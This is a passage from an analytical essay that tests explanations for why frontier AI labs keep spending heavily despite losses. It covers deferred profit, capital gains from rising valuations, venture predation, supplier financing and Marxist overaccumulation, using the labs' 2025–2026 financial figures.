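We can also apply a crude version of Amodei's test to a whole year of research. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $10.8 billion. Its total operating costs in 2025 were about $12.7 billion. At least $2.5 billion of that went on a copyright settlement and on serving customers, so research can't have cost more than about $10.2 billion. The test is generous, because some of the 2026 sales came from models that Anthropic finished that year, but Anthropic needed only six months of sales to cover a full year of earlier research.

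OpenAI does worse, with an operating loss of 238% of revenue in 2024 and 160% in 2025, and an adjusted loss of 109% in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio is improving, but the loss in dollars keeps growing, as it would for either of the two invented labs. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025 because its inference costs quadrupled.

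The same test for OpenAI compares $19.2 billion of research spending in 2025 with projected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. To recover that spending within the year, OpenAI would have to keep 55 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference. At a gross margin between 33% and 43%, it would recover only 60% to 80%. It could still come out ahead if its 2025 research keeps bringing in revenue in 2027, or if its margin has improved as much as Anthropic's. But on these figures, OpenAI looks more like the lab that earns back 90% of its money than the one that doubles it.

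### Accepting a probable loss

A profit-seeking investor may sensibly back a lab that will probably never make a profit, as in the earlier example of a one-in-ten chance at $1 trillion. The chance can be smaller if the prize is bigger. A $50 billion bet with a 5% chance of $2 trillion, and otherwise nothing, has the same expected return of $100 billion. Investors who could make twenty separate bets like this would spend $1 trillion and, on average, win once and collect $2 trillion.

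Evidence that a lab will probably fail therefore doesn't show that its backers have a motive other than profit. They can accept that failure is the most likely outcome and still invest.

The prize in this example is no longer far-fetched. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, and they began trading at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But that price reflects what buyers will pay for the company, not what it earns. If investors paid 25 times annual profit, a $2 trillion company would have to make $80 billion a year in profit, more than Anthropic's yearly *revenue* at its third-quarter pace.

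The calculation is also very sensitive to guesses about probability. The bet breaks even at 2.5%, so an investor who estimates 5% should buy and one who estimates 2% should refuse. I doubt anyone can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance for a business with no close precedent.

The value of the bet also depends on when the $2 trillion arrives. If it arrives in ten years and the investor wants a 10% annual return, it is worth about $770 billion today, and a 5% chance of it is worth less than $39 billion. The bet is worth making only if the money arrives within about seven years.

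No one can really make twenty separate bets on frontier labs, because there are only a few of them, and whatever ruins one, such as weak demand for AI, would probably hurt the rest. The labs are also competing for much the same customers, so together they could spend more than the prize is worth. This risk matters most for the view that firms are buying a strategic position.

### The Amazon comparison

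People who hold this view often mention Amazon. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes how Amazon won customers with low prices, free shipping and, for years, no sales tax in most American states, and only later had to make a profit. It predicts a similar end to cheap AI, because shareholders in listed labs will want higher margins. Sevilla and colleagues make the same point with Uber.

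Amazon shows that people who want profit can put up with years of losses, but it is much weaker evidence that the labs' losses will pay off. In 2000, its worst year, Amazon lost about $1.4 billion, roughly half its revenue of $2.8 billion. It reported its first full-year profit for 2003. OpenAI was still losing more than its revenue in late 2026.

Amazon's spending also built warehouses, software and customer shopping habits that were still useful years later, so the company could slow its expansion and keep most of what it had built. By contrast, GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

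People remember Amazon because it survived. Many online retailers of the same period lost money and then closed, although investors had also seen those losses as investments in later profit.

The labs look better than Amazon did in one respect. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning its existing customers spend around nine times what they spent a year earlier. If customers stay while the models change, the lasting asset is the customer rather than the model. But Sacra also notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release, so the retention figure may overstate their loyalty.

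### Short-lived models and cheap rivals

Amodei's example assumes that the lab can stop increasing its training budget. The lab becomes profitable in 2026 because that budget levels off while its latest model continues to earn twice its cost. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* objects that a lab that stops spending will soon face equally capable open models, which anyone can download and run, at a much lower price. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

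In the terms used above, *r* may depend on *g*. Suppose the lab trains its $10 billion model, then loses its lead, and with it most of its sales, after four months. It collects about $6.7 billion, a third of the $20 billion it expected, and makes a loss in the year it was supposed to become profitable.

Sevilla and colleagues offer several replies. Industries with a few large sellers often make high profits because customers have few alternatives. A lab might pull ahead through a secret technique or more compute, or settle into a niche, as Anthropic has done with coding. Models may also stay useful for longer than GPT-5 did. These replies are more convincing for competition with other closed labs, which have to recover their own costs, than for competition with open models, whose developers give them away. A lab that has stopped improving would have to keep customers through its products,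 its reliability and the trouble of switching.

Cheap rivals also put pressure on prices before any lab slows down. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that the open model Qwen 3.5-35B does as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks, at $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments labs bill by) compared with $3 for Claude.

Falling prices needn't mean falling margins, because the cost of running models falls too. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Anthropic claims it did this "while preserving our margins". The wide price gap also existed through the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's margin on inference reached 85%. Some customers evidently pay much more for a somewhat better model. This doesn't show whether they would pay that much more for an equally good one, which is what matters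 if a lab slows down.

### Contracts that outlast forecasts

Computing capacity, like a factory, takes years to build, so labs have to buy it long before they know how much they will sell. Amodei, quoted in Ma (2026), expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses", but he said Anthropic hasn't ordered compute as though it will certainly arrive in mid-2027, because a company that did so would "go bankrupt" if the AI came a year later.

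A lab can therefore be right that profit will eventually come and still fail because it invested too early. The model-by-model account leaves out this problem, since in Amodei's example the income always arrives on time.

Anthropic has committed to far more spending than its customers have committed to purchases. Sacra reports that customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September 2026, against $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay for compute and other commitments in the following 12 months. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who pay for what they use and can use less.

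Defenders of this view reply that demand has kept exceeding forecasts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and had grown another 3.5 times by August 2026, to $105 billion. Buying too little compute has also cost labs money, as when Anthropic turned to expensive short-term capacity.

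Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and fell just short of breaking even. At that ratio, it would need about $177 billion of revenue a year to support the deals. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. If revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach $177 billion in about a year, or in nearly two years if the rate halves. Anthropic will be paying for capacity under most of the deals in 2027. It can cancel the SpaceX lease, which accounts for roughly a third of the $103 billion, but most of the others commit it to paying even if demand falls short.

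## The view that rising valuations reward the race

A lab's owners can sell their shares before finding out whether it will earn enough to pay for its contracts. If they sell for more than they paid, they make a capital gain, whose size depends on what the buyer will pay rather than on what the lab has earned. Owners seeking capital gains can therefore profit from a lab that loses money every year.

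### How owners gain while the company loses

In an example loosely based on OpenAI, an investor pays $3 billion for 1% of a company valued at $300 billion. Over the next year, the company loses $40 billion. It then sells new shares amounting to a tenth of the company for $85.2 billion, which values it at $852 billion. The money covers the loss and leaves $45.2 billion for future losses. The first investor's shares have been diluted from 1% of the company to 0.9%, but they are now worth about $7.7 billion, more than two and a half times what she paid.

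Everyone who owned shares at the start, including founders and staff, gains in the same proportion. The total value of their shares rose from $300 billion to $767 billion, a gain of $467 billion in a year when the company lost $40 billion.

These gains exist only on paper until the owners sell, and the price could fall first. But the early investor's stake is worth more than she paid as long as the company is worth more than $333 billion, so the price could fall by about 60% before she lost anything. The newest investors would lose money if the price fell at all.

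Eventually somebody has to own a lab's shares for the sake of its profits. Anthropic set a share price in November 2026 that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, The Tech Portal reports, counting shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. At 25 times annual profit, that valuation would require a profit of $60 billion a year. With a profit margin of 25%, Anthropic would need revenue of $240 billion, about three and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If buyers want a return of 10% a year, the company has to be worth about $2.4 trillion after five years, which would require an annual profit of about $97 billion at the same multiple.

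An early owner can sell at a gain long before anyone knows whether Anthropic will become profitable, as long as a buyer expects that it will. Backers who see the losses as an investment are waiting for the profit itself.

### Venture predation

*Venture Predation*, by the law professors Wansley and Weinstein (2023), describes how start-ups have put this into practice. It starts from predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises its prices to recover its losses. Economists at the University of Chicago doubted that this made sense, because the predator sells the most and so loses the most, and its rivals can come back once prices rise. Since 1993, plaintiffs in US predatory pricing cases have had to show that the predator was likely to recover its losses.

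Wansley and Weinstein argue that the people behind a start-up can profit even if it never recovers its losses. Venture capitalists, who invest other people's money in young companies, fund the start-up while it sells below cost and takes a large share of the market. Then the venture capitalists, and often the founders, sell their shares to investors who believe that the company will recover its losses.

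Venture capitalists have good reasons to like this plan. A fund typically lasts ten years, which leaves five or six years between buying a stake and selling it. Its managers usually keep 20% of the profits. Most of a successful fund's return comes from one or two companies that grow at least tenfold, so the managers push every company to grow quickly and can accept that most will fail. Founders might be more cautious, since most of their wealth is in one company, but they increasingly sell some shares privately, years before the company lists on a stock market.

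The main example is Uber, which raised around $24 billion from private investors and used it to subsidise fares and drivers' pay. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before its 2019 listing and didn't report an operating profit until 2023. Benchmark, an early venture capital investor in Uber, made about $5.8 billion. Wansley and Weinstein don't know whether Uber will ever recover its losses, but they point out that Benchmark's return doesn't depend on it.

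The AI labs fit this account only partly. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's prices were well above the cost of serving its customers. OpenAI is closer to Uber, because it serves a huge number of people free and would have lost money in 2025 even without its research spending. Neither has driven out its main rivals. Uber competed with taxi companies that couldn't raise billions of dollars, but OpenAI competes with Google, which can. Still, the last step in the account, selling shares to people who expect a profit, works equally well whether the company spent its money on cheap taxi rides or on training runs.

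### AGI as a story for investors

*Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), an essay in the quarterly policy journal *American Affairs*, applies the Uber comparison to AI. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The essay argues that investors deliberately created an AI bubble in pursuit of the largest payday any stock market listing has produced.

The argument depends on the gap between what customers pay and what the models cost. OpenAI's forecasts from mid-2025 showed heavy losses through 2028, near break-even in 2029 and a 19% profit margin in 2030. OpenAI didn't publish the assumptions behind them, and American Affairs guesses that the sudden improvement depends on AGI arriving. It then argues that AGI won't arrive in time, because LLMs match statistical patterns and don't understand anything. If the guess and the argument are both right, only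 a false promise supports OpenAI's valuation, which rose from $80 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in September 2025.

On this account, Uber had already shown that a company can win a high valuation with a good story instead of a profitable business. It lost $33 billion between 2010 and 2022, yet it listed at a valuation of about $80 billion. Its executives claimed that it would replace private cars and lead the market in driverless ones, and they presented its opponents as an "evil taxi cartel". American Affairs argues that the promise of AGI helps OpenAI in the same way, since people who expect AI to cure cancer and end poverty are less likely to ask about cash flow.

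The weakest part of this argument is the word "engineered". The essay shows that investors stood to gain and that executives made extravagant claims, but not that they knew the claims were false or planned the boom together. People who sincerely expected AGI would have made the same claims and raised the same money.

The journalist Brian Merchant makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. He starts with a 2019 event where an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company would make money. "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue," Altman replied. OpenAI had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he meant it.

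Merchant finds that OpenAI tends to bring up AGI when it needs money:

- In April 2018, two months after announcing that its largest early donor, Elon Musk, was leaving, it published a charter that made AGI its mission.
- In March 2019, it cited the same mission when it set up a for-profit arm.
- In July 2019, it put AGI in the headline when it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.
- In July 2024, when Merchant thinks corporate customers were getting impatient, it introduced a five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI, which it planned to share with investors.

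The pattern is suggestive, but OpenAI needed money for most of this period, so almost anything it announced would have fallen close to some fundraising. Merchant doesn't compare these moments with quieter ones. He also notes that OpenAI didn't explicitly mention AGI when it announced a much larger $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023. The goal of building AGI may also have created the need for money, since Altman says OpenAI's leaders realised in 2017 that reaching it would take billions of dollars a year.

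Merchant thinks it doesn't matter whether the executives believe in AGI, because talk of it attracts money either way. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which builds on his report, likewise treats such claims as central to the companies' pitch to investors. The appeal of these claims to investors is enough to explain how the labs got their funding, but not why they race, because someone who talks about AGI to raise the share price wants something different from someone who raises money to build AGI.

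### Why informed investors don't sell

If the labs' shares are overpriced, well-informed investors should sell them and bring the price down. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) explain in *Bubbles and Crashes* why they might not.

In their model, share prices grow faster than a safe investment, at first for good reasons. At some unknown moment the price passes the shares' real value, but enthusiastic buyers keep pushing it up. Professional investors then notice one after another that the shares are overpriced, but none of them knows whether she is among the first to notice or the last. The price crashes once enough of them have sold, and none of them can cause the crash alone. An investor who sells early misses the rest of the rise.

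Suppose the shares gain 5% a month more than a safe investment and would lose 40% in a crash. If the chance of a crash in the next month is *p*, holding on pays as long as 5% × (1 − *p*) is more than 40% × *p*, which is true when *p* is below one in nine, or about 11%. So an investor who is certain that the shares are overpriced should still keep them if she thinks the chance of a crash this month is lower than that. In the model, where investors can trade at every instant, they sell when the rate at which they expect a crash exceeds (*g* − *r*)/*β*. Here *g* is the growth rate of the share price, *r* is the safe interest rate, and *β* is the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out.

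This plan would fail if everyone knew when the crash would come. If the date were Friday, they would all sell on Thursday, which would move the crash to Thursday, so they would sell on Wednesday, and so on back to today. In the model, nobody knows when the shares became overpriced, so investors have no shared date to count back from.

Some of these investors must lose, because only a limited number can sell before the crash. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew technology stocks were overvalued during the internet bubble but held them anyway. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said afterwards. Fund managers who stayed out were no safer. The Tiger Fund refused to buy technology stocks and closed because its returns couldn't keep up.

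High prices are therefore poor evidence that informed investors believe in the labs' future profits. But Abreu and Brunnermeier assume a bubble and explain how it lasts, so their model can't show whether AI shares are in one. Analysts do disagree about Anthropic's value. Morningstar put its fair value at $92 a share, Melius Research expects $155 within two years, and the first trade was at $111.50. The model requires this kind of disagreement, but we would expect it about any young company.

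In the model, public news can end a bubble by prompting many investors to sell at once. Wansley and Weinstein give the example of WeWork, an office-rental company that unravelled shortly after it filed its accounts for a listing. Anthropic's filing disclosed an $80.7 billion net loss, but the company still sold 980 million shares instead of 825 million, at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors had been discussing a $2 trillion valuation in early October, so Anthropic's backers may have hoped for more. But the buyers knew about the losses, so if Anthropic's price is a bubble, it doesn't depend on hidden accounts.

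### Who has been paid so far

Most of the gains are still on paper. Anthropic recorded the increase in the value of its convertible notes as a loss, but it was a gain for the holders. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

The founders have gained too. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares* lists holdings of about 240 million to 244 million shares each for six of the seven. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price and $27 billion at the first trade. But the founders and other large holders have agreed not to sell for up to 365 days, and most other existing holders for up to 180 days. These lock-ups stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares just after a listing.

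The lock-ups have large exceptions. Existing holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares early, nearly four times as many as Anthropic sold in the offering. At $83 each, these shares are worth about $300 billion. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day. An engineer with $10 million of shares could sell $1 million worth that day, even though Anthropic had made an operating loss in its latest quarter.

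Early owners also need buyers for their shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering, or about $16 billion of shares, for ordinary retail investors. The company could also qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares regardless of the price.

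The offering makes it hard to apply one part of the venture predation account to Anthropic, which is that venture capitalists use their board seats to push founders towards risk. Anthropic's founders together control 50.1% of the votes, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders can't outvote either. If capital gains push Anthropic to race, they must do it through the founders' and staff's own shares, or through the company's need to raise more money.

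### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Some investors can gain from a lab in a second way, because they also sell to it. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip company gets its $10 billion back, so it has spent only $4 billion. It owns $10 billion of the lab's shares and can report a profit of $6 billion. If its shareholders expect that profit every year and value the company at 25 times annual profit, its market value rises by $150 billion. Critics call this arrangement circular financing.

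The arrangement can fail badly. If the lab collapses, the chip company loses its stake and its customer together, and the $150 billion disappears.

AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Anthropic has promised to pay Broadcom and Google about $282 billion between them. The $26 billion is a little over a third of what Anthropic must pay for its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026. That is a lot of help from suppliers, but customers paid Anthropic about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so most of the money isn't coming from suppliers and then going back to them.

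Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI is a clearer case. Merchant reports that much of the roughly $13 billion came as credits for Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI had to use. Microsoft also got a share of OpenAI's sales and the right to build OpenAI's models into its products. Merchant concludes that Microsoft would profit from nearly any outcome. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than the total Microsoft had pledged by 2023.

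A supplier's shareholders can gain before the supplier delivers anything. Oracle's market value rose 40% after it announced a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with compute, although American Affairs argues that Oracle had no feasible plan to supply it.

### The forecasts against 2026

American Affairs doubted that LLMs would improve enough to bring major revenue growth, and questioned why users who had paid $4 billion in 2024 would soon pay hundreds of billions. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $27 billion, an annual rate of about $108 billion. Even after subtracting the cloud partners' cut of Anthropic's sales, the forecast looks too pessimistic.

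American Affairs also treated OpenAI's revenue as roughly that of the whole industry. Anthropic, which had revenue of $386 million in 2024, has since overtaken OpenAI. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Thousands of businesses have evidently found Claude worth paying for, though Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so the total could fall quickly if a few left.

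American Affairs underestimated OpenAI's losses because it relied on the company's own forecasts, which put total losses through 2026 at $31 billion. OpenAI's operating losses for 2025 and two quarters of 2026 already add up to about $42 billion. The comparison with Uber fits OpenAI's finances but not Anthropic's. Uber's customers paid 56% of the cost of their rides in 2016. OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its costs in 2025 and about 48% in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's covered 97% in that quarter.

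Sceptics also made forecasts about the technology. Storm (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, argued that generative AI had already peaked, and that more chips and data centres would bring rapidly diminishing returns. But open models were still about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, and they should have caught up by then if the closed models had stopped improving when Storm wrote in October 2025. American Affairs claimed that LLMs never had rapidly falling unit costs, yet Anthropic's cost of serving customers seems to have fallen from most of its revenue to a small part of it within a year.

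Some of the sceptics' claims could still be true. Returns can diminish while models improve, if each improvement takes much more compute than the last. The claim that LLMs won't become AGI by 2028 can't be tested yet. And there could be a bubble even if the technology is useful. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that bubbles have often formed around real advances, including railways, electricity and the internet. The evidence from 2026 mostly counts against the idea that the labs' valuations had no basis. It is much weaker evidence on whether capital gains motivate the labs' owners.

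### Why not just make bigger promises?

If a lab's owners only want a higher share price, it isn't obvious why they would spend billions of dollars training a frontier model when they could promise AGI for almost nothing.

One reason is that investors can check how good a lab's models are. Anyone can try a new model, and business customers can move their work to another lab. A lab that promised AGI but released weak models would soon lose customers, and then investors.

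A high valuation also makes training cheaper for a lab's existing owners. Suppose a lab sells $40 billion of new shares and spends all the money on a training run. The existing owners come out ahead if the run raises the company's value by more than $40 billion. A run of that size would have had to raise OpenAI's value by half when the company was worth $80 billion, but by only 5% at $800 billion. Rising valuations can therefore speed up the race even if nobody expects a profit soon. Falling valuations should likewise slow it down, so the market falls of late 2026 are a useful test.

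Capital gains can also make owners cautious. A founder with $20 billion in shares that he can't yet sell has a lot to lose if a dangerous release or a lawsuit sinks the price. Owners who want capital gains have reason to do whatever investors reward, which for now is growth.

These replies bring the view closer to the one based on later profit. If investors check a lab's models and revenue before they buy, they are looking for signs that it will earn money. The two views then disagree about whether the people running the labs expect those profits themselves or only expect to sell shares to people who do.

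How much founders sell would be some evidence of whether they expect large profits. Anthropic's founders have mostly held their shares since 2021, but a private company's shares are hard to sell, and the lock-up will restrict their sales until as late as November 2027. If they then sell most of their shares while promising enormous future profits, it will be hard to believe that they expect those profits. Modest sales would show very little, since anyone with $20 billion in a single company has good reason to diversify.

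## The Marxist view that surplus capital needs an outlet

Rising share prices explain how some owners can gain from a lab that loses money. Marxist writers use overaccumulation to explain why so much money is available to buy the shares.

On this view, the labs' losses support an explanation based on capital accumulation, because investors with plenty of safe, profitable options would be less willing to fund years of losses. The argument rests on three ideas from Marx.

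### The falling rate of profit

Marx thought profit comes from workers' labor. Suppose a worker produces enough in four hours to cover her wage, but works for eight. Her employer keeps what she makes in the other four hours, which Marx calls surplus value. In his view, machines and materials only pass on the value they already have.

The rate of profit is *s* / (*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *v* is wages and *c* is spending on machines and materials. If a firm spends $50 on machines and materials and $50 on wages, and gets $50 of surplus value, its rate of profit is 50%. If it then automates and spends $150 on machines and materials, with wages and surplus value unchanged, the rate falls to 25%. Marx calls *c* / *v* the organic composition of capital, which rises from 1 to 3 in this example.

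This part of Marx's theory describes a coordination failure. Firms automate because the first one to do so gains by producing more cheaply than its rivals and selling at the old price. The rivals then copy it, the price falls, and all the firms end up with more machinery and a lower rate of profit.

Marx called the fall a tendency because other forces can offset it. Employers can cut wages or lengthen the working day, and machines can become cheaper. If the workers in the example produced $100 of surplus value after automation, the rate would return to 50%.

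### Overaccumulation

Owners want to reinvest their profits, but they may run out of good places to do it. Suppose an economy has $1,000 billion of capital that earns $100 billion a year. The owners add another $100 billion, but they can't find more workers or customers, so total profit stays the same and the average return drops from 10% to about 9%. This is an extreme case of overaccumulation. In milder cases, the new capital earns something, but less than its owners are used to.

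The geographer David Harvey calls the usual outlet for surplus capital a "spatio-temporal fix". Owners invest the surplus in new places, or in long projects that don't have to pay off for years. They can do both by building an AI data centre. But the fix may only postpone the problem, because the finished data centre adds to the capital that has to earn a profit.

### Fictitious capital

A share or a bond is a claim on future income, and its price can change while production stays the same. A bond that pays $5 a year forever sells for $100 if buyers want a 5% return, and for $200 if they will accept 2.5%. Marx called such claims fictitious capital, but he didn't mean they were fraudulent, since the bondholder does receive the $5. The income from a share in a loss-making lab, however, is still only a forecast.

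Trading existing shares doesn't use up surplus capital. If one investor buys another's OpenAI shares for $1 million, the seller now has $1 million to invest. The surplus goes into production only when somebody spends it on things like buildings, chips and wages. A lab that sells new shares and spends the money on compute does this very quickly.

### Three versions of the argument

The most detailed version of this view is *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (tripleC, 2026), by the social scientist Scott Timcke. He calls AI investment a "crisis response within financialised capitalism". Labs spend heavily on computing and comparatively little on labour, so he infers that their organic composition of capital, roughly the ratio of the two, is rising. He estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020 and GPT-4 about $100 million in 2023, and he cites projections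 of $500 million to $1 billion for later models. Cheaper computing doesn't help, because competition pushes labs to spend the savings on larger models. Investors cover the losses in exchange for claims on profits that may never arrive.

Timcke combines this with the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi's argument that capital in a declining leading power moves from production into finance. Britain went through this as German and American industry caught up. Timcke thinks the AI boom shows the United States doing something similar, although he accepts that data centres are also productive investment.

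Queen's University's *The AI bubble isn't new*, by the doctoral student Elliot Goodell Ugalde, starts from surplus capital instead of the labs' costs. Low interest rates and pandemic-era money swelled companies' balance sheets, while tariffs and export controls closed off investment abroad, so the money went into technology shares. "Bubbles are not accidents, but recurring mechanisms for absorbing surplus capital," Goodell Ugalde writes. This explanation would apply equally well to a bubble in something other than AI. The article also claims that the money circulates without any basis in real economic activity, which is hard to reconcile with its later point that data centres and chip plants absorb enormous physical investment.

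New Left Review's *After AI* also describes a "decades-long supercycle of fictitious capital", but it says the big technology companies plan to keep prices low until businesses depend on AI, and then charge more. The essay cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI providers need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on the expected spending. Customers will be able to afford the higher prices if AI makes them more productive. Otherwise, they may have to pay anyway because leaving would cost too much.

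This version is close to the view that losses are investments in later profit, and it doesn't need a falling rate of profit. Timcke expects large losses of capital however the boom ends, whereas in New Left Review's account a crash could leave the biggest companies stronger. The plan this version describes fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, as does the comparison with Uber.

### Where a lab's dollar goes

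Marxists can accept that a lab makes no profit because they look at capital as a whole, and the companies that supply the labs are very profitable.

Amazon (2026) reported that AWS, its cloud business, had operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion for Google Cloud in the same quarter. The chip designer Nvidia earned more than either, with operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October.

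| Company | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | +77.5 | +67 cents |
| AWS | 46.0 | +17.8 | +39 cents |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | +11.1 | +36 cents |
| CoreWeave | 3.7 | +0.2 | +6 cents |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3 cents |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | −10.9 | −109 cents |

Revenue and operating results are in billions of dollars. OpenAI's result is probably an adjusted figure.

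Suppose a lab pays AWS $1 for compute. At its average margin, AWS keeps 39 cents as operating profit and spends 61 cents. If 30 cents of that goes to Nvidia for chips, Nvidia keeps about 20 cents and spends 10 on its own suppliers and staff. Together, the two companies make about 59 cents of profit from the lab's dollar. The 30 cents is an assumption, and AWS's margin on AI may differ from its average. Amazon and Google also design some of their own chips, so some of their chip spending doesn't go to Nvidia.

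CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company whose customers include OpenAI, kept 6 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income in the third quarter, but its net interest cost was 23 cents (CoreWeave, 2026). Its lenders earned about four times its operating income, and it made a net loss of $709 million.

The larger cloud companies are profitable but short of cash. Amazon's free cash flow over the 12 months to September was −$42.4 billion, mostly because of AI investment. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, when the company also issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026). Nvidia gets the money for its chips early, while a cloud company takes several years to recover what it spent on them.

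The cloud companies' profits therefore depend on how long the chips stay useful. According to New Left Review, chips may be almost worthless after five years, when many data-centre loans need refinancing. So far, demand has been strong enough to keep old chips valuable. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that rents for Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020.

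The labs' losses can account for only a small part of Nvidia's profit. OpenAI and Anthropic lost about $11.5 billion between them in the third quarter, and Nvidia's operating income was nearly seven times as much. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales went to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. These companies can pay with income from their other businesses and with borrowed money.

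### Does capital as a whole gain?

In the example, 41 cents of the dollar did not become profit for AWS or Nvidia. Some of it went to workers, power companies and chip manufacturers. Suppose whoever received the 41 cents spends all of it, and every cent eventually becomes some other firm's profit. Other firms have then made a dollar of profit and the lab has spent a dollar of its investors' money, so in Marx's terms capital has gone from M back to M.

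For invested money to return as a larger sum (Marx's M′), someone has to add money, most obviously customers who pay to use the model. A lab's losses can shift profit from its backers to its suppliers, but they can't create a gain for backers and suppliers combined. The race therefore makes sense for capital as a whole only if AI eventually earns more than it costs, which the explanation based on later profit also assumes.

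Nobody invests on behalf of capital as a whole, either. A pension fund that loses money on OpenAI gains nothing from Nvidia's success unless it also owns Nvidia shares. Some investors have a stake in both, including suppliers that own part of a lab and large funds that hold the whole market, so they have less reason to mind a lab's losses. Other investors need to expect a profit or a capital gain. To explain why they invest, the Marxist account has to rely on one of the first two answers.

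### Timcke's claims and the labs' accounts

Timcke wrote before Anthropic published its accounts. He notes that no audited figures were available for the leading labs, and he calls his claim about their rising organic composition of capital an inference. Figures published since then support some of his claims and contradict others.

They support his claim about the scale of investment. Compute and infrastructure made up a little over half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, and nearly all of its commitments are for more compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's losses are also as persistent as he says. But the summary figures don't show how much of Anthropic's other operating costs went on wages, so they don't establish the ratio his theory depends on.

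Anthropic's results are harder for him to explain. He describes "potentially permanent barriers to profitability", but Anthropic has since had a profitable quarter, and it earns far more per dollar of compute than it did in early 2025. He also expects free models to cap prices, yet Anthropic's margin on serving customers improved while cheap rivals were available.

Some of his claims about costs conflict. He says a trained model can serve more users at almost no extra cost, but also that OpenAI loses money on each request. OpenAI's accounts fit neither claim well, since its cost of revenue in 2025 was about 57% of revenue, which is far from zero but less than customers paid.

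Timcke also overstates how much growth OpenAI's valuation required. He argues that a $300 billion valuation on $12 billion of revenue implied either a 25-fold rise in revenue or a dramatic improvement in margins. But a company with a 25% margin, valued at 25 times annual profit, needs only $48 billion of revenue to be worth $300 billion, which is four times what OpenAI had. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue had already reached about $40 billion, though its margin was not close to 25% and investors by then valued it at much more than $300 billion.

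### Doubts about the falling rate of profit

Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the idea that only labour creates surplus value. Without that premise, replacing workers with machines needn't reduce profit.

Others accept Marx's framework for the sake of argument but doubt his conclusion. In 1942 the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson objected that better machines raise what each worker produces. If wages don't rise as fast as output, surplus value per worker goes up and may outweigh the extra spending on machines.

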